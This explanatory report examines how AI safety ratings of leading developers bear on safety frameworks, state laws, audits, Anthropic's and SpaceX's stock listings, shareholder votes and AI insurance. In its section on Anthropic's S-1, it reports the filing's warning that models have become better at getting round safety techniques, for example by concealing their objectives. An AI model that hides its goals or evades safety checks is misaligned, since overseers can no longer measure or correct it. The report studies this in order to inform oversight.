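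Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3.0, a rewrite, came out after their assessment period had closed, but they credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, after the rewrite, so the 34% should not be used as a score for Anthropic's current policy.

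Under SaferAI's method, losing the pledge would probably lower Anthropic's score only slightly. The old version of the framework scored 50% on the criterion for pausing, level with OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It lost marks because Anthropic was firm about pausing training but vague about withdrawing a model already in use. An average criterion makes up about 1.5% of the total, so if this one has average weight, falling from 50% to zero would lower the overall score by less than one percentage point. The new risk reports and outside reviews could raise the score by more than that. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did raise Anthropic's grade for its framework after the rewrite.

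Any score that averages many criteria lets gains on some offset losses on others. A company that removes its stopping rule can therefore recover points through better documentation elsewhere. But documentation can't fully replace the rule, because a framework is meant to stop a company from going ahead when it isn't safe to do so. SaferAI could limit this problem by capping the total score of any company without a firm commitment to stop.

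### How the law raises the stakes

Frameworks began as voluntary, but legislators are making them compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contain similar rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people.

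Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. Suppose a company writes that it will test every model for help with biological weapons at least 30 days before release. Testing a model only 20 days before release would violate that framework, but not one saying that the company "may conduct testing as appropriate". SaferAI would score the first version higher, so a company that wants a good score has to accept more legal risk. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are supposed to create this kind of legal risk.

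Companies can also split their promises between documents. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance document uses figures close to the legal ones, 50 deaths or $1 billion, while the scaling policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for much more extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence. SaferAI scored the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive, but a regulator may care more about the compliance document. A buyer or insurer relying on the score should check which document it covers.

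Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and they agree to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, with a margin for error. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, so the AI Office could use the detailed marks to decide which improvements to ask for. METR's (2025) outline for a framework under the code also has sections on whether the teams that test models are qualified and have adequate resources.

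### What an auditor could check

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California has passed a law on AI auditors. An auditor with access to a company can check things that SaferAI cannot learn from a document, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and ran them before the release, whether the people who approved the release saw the results, and whether the safeguards were working on the day of release or were added later.

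Access to unpublished material can help outside reviewers test a company's safety claims. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and it gave METR unpublished material to help assess that argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though this does not mean the risk was high. SaferAI could have given Anthropic credit for promising the report, but SaferAI's method does not test whether the report's argument is sound.

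How much the legal audits add will depend on their scope and the auditors' independence. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion. If companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient.

An audit's scope matters just as much. An auditor who checks only whether Larkfield followed its framework would pass it, even though its thresholds are too high for any dangerous model to cross. To catch this, the auditor would need the authority to judge whether the thresholds make sense. Anthropic's old policy excluded that kind of judgement from its annual reviews, but SaferAI still gave the policy 75% for them.

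## Investors: the Anthropic and SpaceX listings and shareholder votes

Two developers in the Future of Life Institute's index listed on the US stock market in 2026: SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns xAI, in June, and Anthropic in November. A company that lists must disclose its risks to investors, and analysts publish reports on what they think the shares are worth and why. If investors use safety ratings, some of these disclosures and reports should mention the ratings.

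A limited search found no prospectus, analyst's note, fund policy or shareholder filing that cites a published AI safety rating. Investors do discuss safety, but they mostly ask what a failure would cost the company.

### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

A company files an S-1 to sell shares to the public in the United States. The filing describes the company's finances and the main risks of investing. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

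The length of the risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor and expert on stock market listings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Companies also have a legal motive to do so, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about.

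Anthropic's S-1 filing includes an unusual warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic's ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result". This matters for safety ratings because raters give companies credit for running tests that may become less informative.

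Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to list. Both could be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

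The risk factors in an S-1 cover dangers that are financially material to the company, meaning those that "could adversely affect our business". Larkfield's £40 million pension fraud would therefore not need a mention unless Larkfield might have to pay for it.

Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. Part of the safety risk to Anthropic's shares therefore comes from its competitors. An investor worried about this would need to look at the worst grade in the index as well as Anthropic's own.

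No rating appears in press accounts of Anthropic's S-1, although the company came first in the index. Its grade was a C+, which is awkward to advertise, and investors can sue a company over claims in its prospectus.

### Two listings and two grades

Anthropic first aimed to sell its shares at $70 to $78, but set the price at $83 on 18 November. The shares rose as much as 34% when trading opened the next day, then closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price, while the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, and they opened 11% higher at $150, The Tech Portal reports.

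Anthropic had a C+ from the Future of Life Institute throughout. xAI had a D when SpaceX listed and received an F in July. We can't tell from the two listings whether investors were keener on the safer company.

A first-day rise measures the gap between the offer price and the price investors would pay, so a large rise may only mean that the sellers set the offer price too low. If investors valued Anthropic's C+, its banks would have noticed while collecting orders, and the offer price would already have reflected it. xAI's F came out after SpaceX had listed, so it could not have affected the offer price.

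xAI is also only part of SpaceX. SpaceX bought it for $250 billion, between a sixth and a fifth of the combined company's estimated value. Suppose that the D made investors value xAI 10% lower than they otherwise would. SpaceX would then be worth about 2% less, or $2.70 a share. Nobody could have detected this, because investors disagreed about far larger sums. The research firm Morningstar (2026) valued the shares at $63 and estimated that buyers at $135 were paying a premium of $72 for ambitions such as chip factories and Mars colonies. Morningstar's *When Unicorns Fly* did describe the AI business as a material threat to SpaceX's value, but in the context of how widely its commercial prospects could vary.

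The two companies also differ in their businesses. SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet, while Anthropic sells AI models, mostly to businesses. They have different founders and growth rates, and they listed five months apart. Because each company has only one listing, any of these differences could explain a gap in price.

Private valuations allow a slightly better comparison because they cover three developers at about the same date. The table compares the institute's winter grades with figures from *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a June note from PitchBook, a research firm owned by Morningstar. The last column shows how much investors were paying for each dollar of annual revenue.

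| Company | Safety grade, Winter 2025 | PitchBook business score, out of 10 | Valuation ÷ annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 8.2 | 20.5 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 4.8 | 26–34 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | 5.0 | 78.1 |

xAI had the worst safety grade and the highest valuation relative to revenue, but this is poor evidence that investors dislike safety. Its valuation comes from a merger between two companies that Elon Musk ran, and its small revenue inflates the ratio. Someone could easily pick a measure to argue that investors favor safety or that they dislike it.

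### What analysts scored instead

PitchBook's score has five parts:

- Revenue quality (25%): how much customers spend and whether they stay.
- Capital efficiency (20%): how much revenue the company earns for each dollar it has raised.
- Governance optionality (20%): the company's legal form, who controls it and what freedom it will have after listing.
- Moat durability (20%): how hard it would be for competitors to take its customers.
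- Compute independence (15%): whether it has secure access to computing power.

None of them measures safety. PitchBook placed xAI slightly above OpenAI, while the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI nearly twice as many points as it gave xAI.

Both the business score and the safety index cover governance, but for different reasons. PitchBook wanted to know whether Anthropic's founders would keep control and what would become of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, because the answers could delay the listing or limit shareholders' rights. A trust with the power to stop a profitable but dangerous release might therefore raise a company's safety grade and lower its business score.

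Rolfes discussed safety more directly in an interview, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. He called rogue AI a real investment risk but treated it as an operational one that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and loss of customers' trust. He advised investors to look in the S-1 for safety incidents and for the company's testing and monitoring. He also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit earnings from the company's best models. A safety rater would usually count those safeguards in the company's favour.

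Morningstar's *Anthropic IPO* valued the shares at $92 and told investors to concentrate on three questions:

- Will businesses keep adopting AI?
- Will models keep improving enough to open new markets?
- Can Anthropic capture the value that its models create?

Morningstar listed "safety alignment training" among the intangible assets that give Anthropic an advantage over competitors, but credited the company's power to charge high prices to its lead in coding and cybersecurity. In Morningstar's pessimistic scenario, the shares are worth $25 because businesses adopt AI slowly, models improve less than expected and new data centres arrive late. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) lists three developments that could overturn its optimism about leading developers: strong free models, small models that run on people's own devices, and public opposition to data centres. Neither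 the scenario nor the list includes a safety disaster.

Other analysts also wrote mainly about growth and costs, with slight exceptions. Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, valued the shares at about $76, partly because of regulatory pressure, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* (2026). The German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) sums up the broker Citizens' case as "founders, safety, chips", but describes only the founders and chips. All these notes came from firms outside the group of banks that sold the shares, because those banks had to wait before publishing their own.

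### How to test whether a rating moves a share price

An event study would test whether a company's shares move unusually on the day its rating comes out. A researcher starts with several months of earlier prices and estimates how the share normally follows the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's average daily return when the market return is zero. The abnormal return is the actual return on the day minus the expected return.

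Suppose Larkfield is a listed company with an α of zero and a β of 1.5. It gets a D on a day when the market rises 1%, so the expected return on its shares is 1.5%. They fall 0.5% instead, which is an abnormal return of −2%. But if the shares' daily return typically differs from the expected return by about 2.5%, a 2% difference is ordinary and could have nothing to do with the grade.

Averaging over many ratings reduces this noise. With five listed companies and the same daily variation, the average abnormal return would have to reach about 2.2% to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Four editions of the index would give 20 observations and lower the required return to about 1.1%, or about $12 billion for a company worth $1.1 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price. In practice the required return would be higher, because AI shares tend to rise and fall together.

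Share prices also respond only to unexpected news. If investors already expected xAI to get an F, publishing the grade would not move the price, however much they cared about it. The researcher has to compare each grade with what investors expected, perhaps using the previous grade to estimate that. The scores of the top three companies barely changed between the last two editions, so investors had little news to react to.

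It is unclear whether anyone has run such a study on an AI safety rating. Until late 2026 it would have been hard to do well, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba Cloud were parts of much larger companies. Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible when the next edition comes out.

The market has already reacted to a safety decision, though not to a rating. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares rose 8% to $99, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new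 pressure* had warned of the opposite reaction, saying analysts might judge the company "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a better product first.

The rise is hard to interpret. Investors may have thought a more careful Anthropic would be worth more. They may also have liked Amodei's call, in the same essay, for regulation that would slow the whole industry, which could protect Anthropic from competitors. Other news could have contributed, and the shares had only six earlier trading days from which to estimate their normal behavior. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Coverage Initiated by Analysts at CLSA*, a page from an investor news feed, listed the delay as bad news for the shares on a day when they rose again.

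### How shareholders have voted on AI

Existing shareholders can try to influence a company by putting proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report or a new policy, and the company can usually ignore the result.

Anthropic's founders, like those of many technology companies, can outvote all other shareholders. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, The Tech Portal reports. Public shareholders who wanted a safer Anthropic, or a less cautious one, would have to persuade the founders or sell their shares. Selling would not hurt the company quickly, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share offering. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases and may need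 investors again.

Campaigners therefore often quote independent support, which excludes the shares of founders and other insiders. In 2024, a proposal about AI and misinformation won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta, and a similar one won 45.7% at Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). Open MIC is a campaign group that helped file both proposals. Of the 18 AI proposals that shareholders voted on across the market in 2025, eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of those won more than 30%, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026).

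Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell to an average of 7.6% of all votes in 2026, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises funds on how to vote. Its percentages include the founders' shares, so they can't be compared directly with Majority Action's.

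Alphabet's founders have extra votes through shares that carry ten votes each. A proposal to give every share one vote received 31% of votes, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support would have been 96% without the ten-vote shares. If the holders of those shares also opposed the AI proposals, excluding their shares would roughly triple support for them. Support for a proposal on how Alphabet obtains its training data would rise from 12.3% to about 38%. Support for making the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI would rise from 3.7% to only about 11%.

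Glass Lewis thinks investors were reluctant to overrule a board without evidence of a clear problem, and that some may have worried about overloading audit committees. Investors may therefore still care about AI oversight despite a low vote on that proposal. The fall since 2024 also fits a wider decline. The law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that environmental and social proposals in general received much less support than governance proposals. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies put 334 shareholder proposals of all kinds to a vote in the latest season, down from 627 two seasons earlier.

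Few of the votes concern what safety raters measure. The most popular AI proposal of 2026 at the three companies asked Amazon how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets, and it received 18.4% support. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* describes earlier proposals on child safety, misinformation, weapons, water use and jobs. A shareholder could support all of these without having a view on whether a company tests its models for the ability to help someone make biological weapons.

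If a leading proxy adviser started using a safety rating in its advice, that rating could shift many votes, because many funds take voting advice from the same few firms. ISS, a leading adviser, recommended voting for the 2024 proposal at Meta, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. In 2026, Cooley found that proposals ISS backed got much more support than those it didn't, though ISS may partly be backing proposals that investors like anyway. But the advisers may be losing influence. JP Morgan and Wells Fargo have announced that they will replace them with internal AI systems, and Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season, according to Majority Action.

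Investors could also get information about AI safety through ESG ratings, which funds already buy. Morningstar's company reports include both its estimate of what the shares are worth and an ESG risk rating from Sustainalytics, a ratings firm it owns (Morningstar, 2025). It is unclear how much AI safety counts towards that rating or the one from Sustainalytics' competitor MSCI.

### Investors' own policies and frameworks

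Some funds have written their own rules on AI, but Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentions AI explicitly in its voting policy. Two smaller pension funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, do mention it. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, and the British manager L&G have gone further and published what they expect of companies, including risk assessments and independent audits.

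The policies differ on whether harm to people other than shareholders can justify a vote against directors. San Francisco's fund may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused "material harm to shareholders", and otherwise will generally not base its votes on the subject. Railpen, a British pension fund, will consider such a vote if there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. Larkfield's pension fraud harmed thousands of people but not its shareholders, so Railpen could vote against a director over it, while San Francisco's fund generally would not.

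Investors can also question companies in private, which a public rater usually can't. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, scores companies on "Responsible AI Maturity" and uses the results to decide what to raise with them. This is a documented case of an investor using an AI score, but Federated Hermes produces the score itself. It also concentrates on companies that build software on AI models, where it believes it has more influence, rather than on the models' developers.

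*Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), by Lee, Perera and colleagues, sets out the most detailed investor framework. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity developed it after interviewing 28 companies in eight sectors. An investor first considers how a company uses AI and what harm those uses could do, then applies ten indicators of how well the company governs AI. If the risks seem high enough, the investor makes a deeper assessment based on principles such as fairness, privacy and reliability.

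Keck (2024) reports that 40% of the companies interviewed had a policy on responsible AI, but only 10% had published one. A rating based on public documents would therefore have missed the policies at three in four of the companies that had one. The true share of companies with a policy is probably lower than 40%, because about a third of those invited declined to take part, some because they had done little with AI.

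Lee and colleagues say that investors gave the framework positive feedback, but this doesn't show that any fund changed a decision because of it. The framework covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so a bank could do well on it while buying its models from the developer with the lowest safety grade.

### Whether investors will price safety

There is a plausible commercial reason for investors to pay for safety. Businesses are starting to let AI agents into their systems, and a failure can do more damage as agents gain more access. Rolfes argues, in Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios*, that free models often lack the guardrails and safety record that businesses want for high-stakes work, which helps developers such as Anthropic keep their prices up. If he is right, safety earns money and investors should eventually pay for it, though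 they may not have caught up yet. Mishra, who works for ISS's parent company, thinks it unclear whether markets have fully priced AI's risks.

Large funds that own shares in thousands of companies have a further reason to care about safety, because they can lose money on the rest of their portfolios if one developer causes a financial crisis or a wave of cyberattacks. Such a fund could gain from making Larkfield safer even if Larkfield's own profits fell. Majority Action makes a version of this argument. But a fund that put pressure on Larkfield would bear the cost itself, while every other fund shared the benefit. Selling its Larkfield shares would not protect the fund much, because it would still own the companies that Larkfield might harm.

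The evidence so far better supports the view that investors will price only liability and delay. Analysts discuss safety when it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, and limited liability caps what shareholders can lose even from a lawsuit. Suppose a developer worth $1.1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so their expected loss is at most $11 billion. Insurance would not cover much of the rest, because the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity for such a loss, according to the S-1.

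The risk of human extinction, however high, gives investors no financial reason to prefer a safer company. An investor who sells Anthropic's shares out of fear of extinction has to put the money into something else, which would be just as worthless afterwards.

Existing legal penalties add little pressure. The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. By comparison, a six-week delay that reduced a single quarter's revenue by 1% would cost the company $170 million. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to safety concerns.

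But a delay may mean that a careless developer had to stop work because its agents attacked someone, or that a developer chose to wait until its safeguards were ready. An investor who counts only the lost weeks would mark down both companies equally, while a good safety rating should distinguish between them.

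## Insurers: exclusions, premiums and the lack of claims data

Insurers have a more direct reason than investors to want reliable safety ratings, because they pay for the covered losses their clients cause. But a limited search found no insurer that says it uses a published rating of AI developers in its application forms or pricing. Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI, and the few that sell AI cover mostly assess each client themselves.

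### How a rating would enter a premium

Suppose an insurer has 200 clients that use AI to deal with their customers, and each has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million claim in a year. The expected cost is $100,000 per client, before expenses.

Suppose a rating splits these clients into two equal groups, and the true chance of a claim is 1% in one group and 3% in the other. The fair premiums are then $50,000 and $150,000. If an insurer ignored the rating and charged everyone $100,000, a competitor could offer the safer clients cover for $60,000. The first insurer would be left with the clients that cost $150,000 each on average, and would soon lose money. Competition would therefore push insurers to use a rating that predicted claims, even if they had no interest in safety itself. A client that moved from the worse group to the better one would save $100,000 a year, which is the kind of incentive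 raters hope for.

If the rating doesn't predict claims, both groups have a 2% chance of a claim, and the insurer loses an average of $50,000 on each client that gets the discount. It can't recover the loss by charging the other group $150,000, because those clients can buy cover elsewhere for $100,000.

The insurer needs claims data to find out which kind of rating it has. With 100 clients in each group, it would expect one claim a year from the better group and three from the worse. Even if the rating worked perfectly, the better group would have at least as many claims as the worse one in more than one out of five years. The insurer would need about 770 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference within a year.

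Insurers also learn from each client's own record. They decide how far to trust it by credibility weighting:

estimated claim rate = Z × client's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate for similar clients

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of years of experience and k is a constant, which is large when claims are mostly a matter of luck and small when clients differ a lot. In the example above, k is 195. A client with five years and no claims has a Z of 2.5%, so its premium falls from $100,000 to $97,500. A delivery company with 1,000 vans gains 1,000 vehicle-years of experience every year. With the same k, its Z would be about 84% after one year, and its premium would depend mostly on its own record.

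Credibility weighting helps little with a new risk. The client's record is short, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the average for similar clients, and nobody has a reliable average for AI. Records also go out of date quickly. An insurer could learn little about an agent that can issue refunds from five claim-free years with a chatbot that answered questions.

The available figures are limited. US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), which describes a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. But the total from 2020 to 2025 was only a little over 700, according to the trade article *Gallagher Re*. These lawsuits cover subjects including copyright, privacy and discrimination in hiring, so there may be few of any one kind. Gallagher Re produced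 the study with MIT and Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance and benefits if companies worry about being sued.

Insurers also have trouble measuring how much AI their clients use. Zurich North America says companies can't always identify everything their employees do with AI, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting. An insurer that knows the number of claims but not the amount of use can't calculate a claim rate.

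A good safety rating would be especially valuable to insurers without a claims history, because they could use it instead. But they would need claims data to find out whether the rating was good.

### Excluding AI from ordinary policies

Most US commercial insurers build their policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO has written optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could start adding to general liability policies in January 2026. There are three main versions:

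- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

The exclusions are broad. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, they define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. They apply to any covered type of injury "arising out of" such a system. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, explains that a builder who used a chatbot for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could lose cover if that estimate contributed to an accident. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an even broader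 exclusion for claims resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Insurers file their forms state by state, so one company could account for dozens of records. An insurer may use a form that is in force, but may not have added it to any policy. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), nonetheless treats the records as a count of policies.

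Insurers' statements support the more cautious reading. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG later said that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The number may become clearer as companies renew their policies.

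Exclusions treat every developer alike, which is the opposite of what safety raters want. The builder would lose cover whether the estimate came from a model made by Anthropic, which has a C+, or by xAI, which has an F. If exclusions became universal, general liability insurers would have no use for a safety rating.

Lam defends exclusions, arguing that an insurer that can't exclude a risk its premium doesn't cover may refuse the client altogether. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes them. In October 2026 it told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so it has a commercial reason to want broad policies. Its threat could still matter, because insurers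 that exclude AI may lose clients who want the cover.

Most of the AI risk that insurers now carry is "silent", meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Aon, another large broker, puts the share at more than 90%. Insurers therefore already cover AI risk, mostly without pricing it.

### When one model fails for thousands of clients

Insurers can cope with expensive accidents that happen independently. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. AI Central reports that he was more worried about a fault in a widely used model leading to thousands of claims at once, which insurers call correlated loss.

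An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million claim, would expect about 20 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, there would be more than 35 in fewer than one year in a thousand, so the insurer could be fairly safe with $175 million available.

Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and the 2% is the chance of a fault that hits them all. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $5 billion in the other. It would need access to $4.9 billion beyond the $100 million collected in premiums. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each client would have to pay about $392,000 on top of the $100,000. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, could reduce this cost by spreading the risk more widely, but many of their other clients may depend on the same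 model.

The example is extreme, since a fault would rarely harm every client equally, but businesses rely heavily on a few developers. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) describes an incident involving data access by a popular business AI tool, and notes that the concentration of the office software market could make this kind of loss more likely. AI can also repeat a mistake many times within one company. National Law Review's *Client Alert* points out that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, compared with one for an employee's bad email.

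Developer ratings would be more useful for correlated losses than for ordinary claims. An ordinary claim depends heavily on how the client uses the model, but a fault that hits thousands of clients comes from the developer. An insurer could, for example, limit how many of its clients rely on a developer rated F.

Discounts based on ratings could also make correlated loss worse. If insurers charged less to clients who used the top-rated developer, more clients would move to it, and one fault in its model would affect more of them. An insurer would have to weigh a lower chance of failure against a larger loss if one occurred.

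### What AI insurance covers and what insurers ask

A few insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Armilla, which sells policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Its policy covers losses from false or misleading output, wrong decisions by agents, leaked data and property damage, according to Armilla (2026). Armilla also sells this cover alongside a cyber policy from Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer that didn't want its cyber cover to pay for AI risks "it was never priced for" (Chaucer and Armilla, 2026).

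These policies can have large gaps. Some cover only models the client declared in advance, and only for their declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do, so a strict black-box exclusion could remove much of the cover a client thought it was buying.

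Insurers say they want several kinds of evidence before they offer cover:

- Philadelphia Indemnity, a US insurer, asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software and services, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*.
- Armilla uses its own databases of AI incidents, lawsuits and regulation, together with the client's audits, test results and monitoring, according to Armilla's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*.
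- Testudo, which has backing from Lloyd's, bases its initial quote on the client's business, what the client uses AI for, and its "base model provider", as its chief executive told Ross (2026).
- Insurers that cover directors and officers against lawsuits look at board oversight, public disclosures, risk registers, model testing and controls on suppliers, according to Aon in TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*.

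None of these accounts mentions a published safety rating. Testudo comes closest, because its quotes depend partly on which developer a client uses. It may judge developers by a safety rating, or by counting lawsuits, since it scans US court records to see where liability comes from. Insurers rarely publish their pricing methods, so some may use ratings without disclosing it.

Insurers have good reasons to prefer their own evidence to published ratings. Armilla can test a client's system directly, while the Future of Life Institute grades the developer mostly from public documents. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters runs far less risk than one that uses the same model to calculate doses, but the developer's grade is the same for both. The grades also do little to distinguish clients. If 95 of an insurer's 100 clients use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all 95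 have a developer graded C or C+.

Insurers could still improve safety without using a public rating. Many AI policies depend on simulations that estimate how often a system will make mistakes. The Wall Street Journal report describes these simulations as a de facto audit. Insurers can also require safeguards as a condition of cover. Armilla says strong governance can lower premiums, but it makes this claim while recruiting sellers of AI testing and governance tools as partners, and it gives no prices or claims data to support it.

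Public ratings might be useful where insurers can't test AI products themselves, provided that the ratings predict claims. A small business that buys a chatbot for $200 a month won't pay for a technical assessment, and neither will its insurer, but a public grade could be cheap enough to use. An alternative is a certificate for the product. A company that arranges AI insurance designed one, AIUC-1, for AI agents.

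### What the leading developers can buy

Anthropic and OpenAI have ordinary business insurance, but they can't buy cover on the scale of the losses they might cause. In its S-1, Anthropic describes the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and warns that it may be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers have no precedent for a catastrophic AI loss, and Anthropic doubts that they have the expertise or capacity to cover one.

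Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said that the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in describing a shortage, but his claim is consistent with the limits available. Munich Re's $50 million limit would cover about 3% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, estimated that a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC also has a product to sell, and nobody can check its estimate against past cases.

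People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The company was considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims itself. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay the copyright settlement. Anthropic's cash reserves could cover many such losses, but not the largest potential losses described in its S-1.

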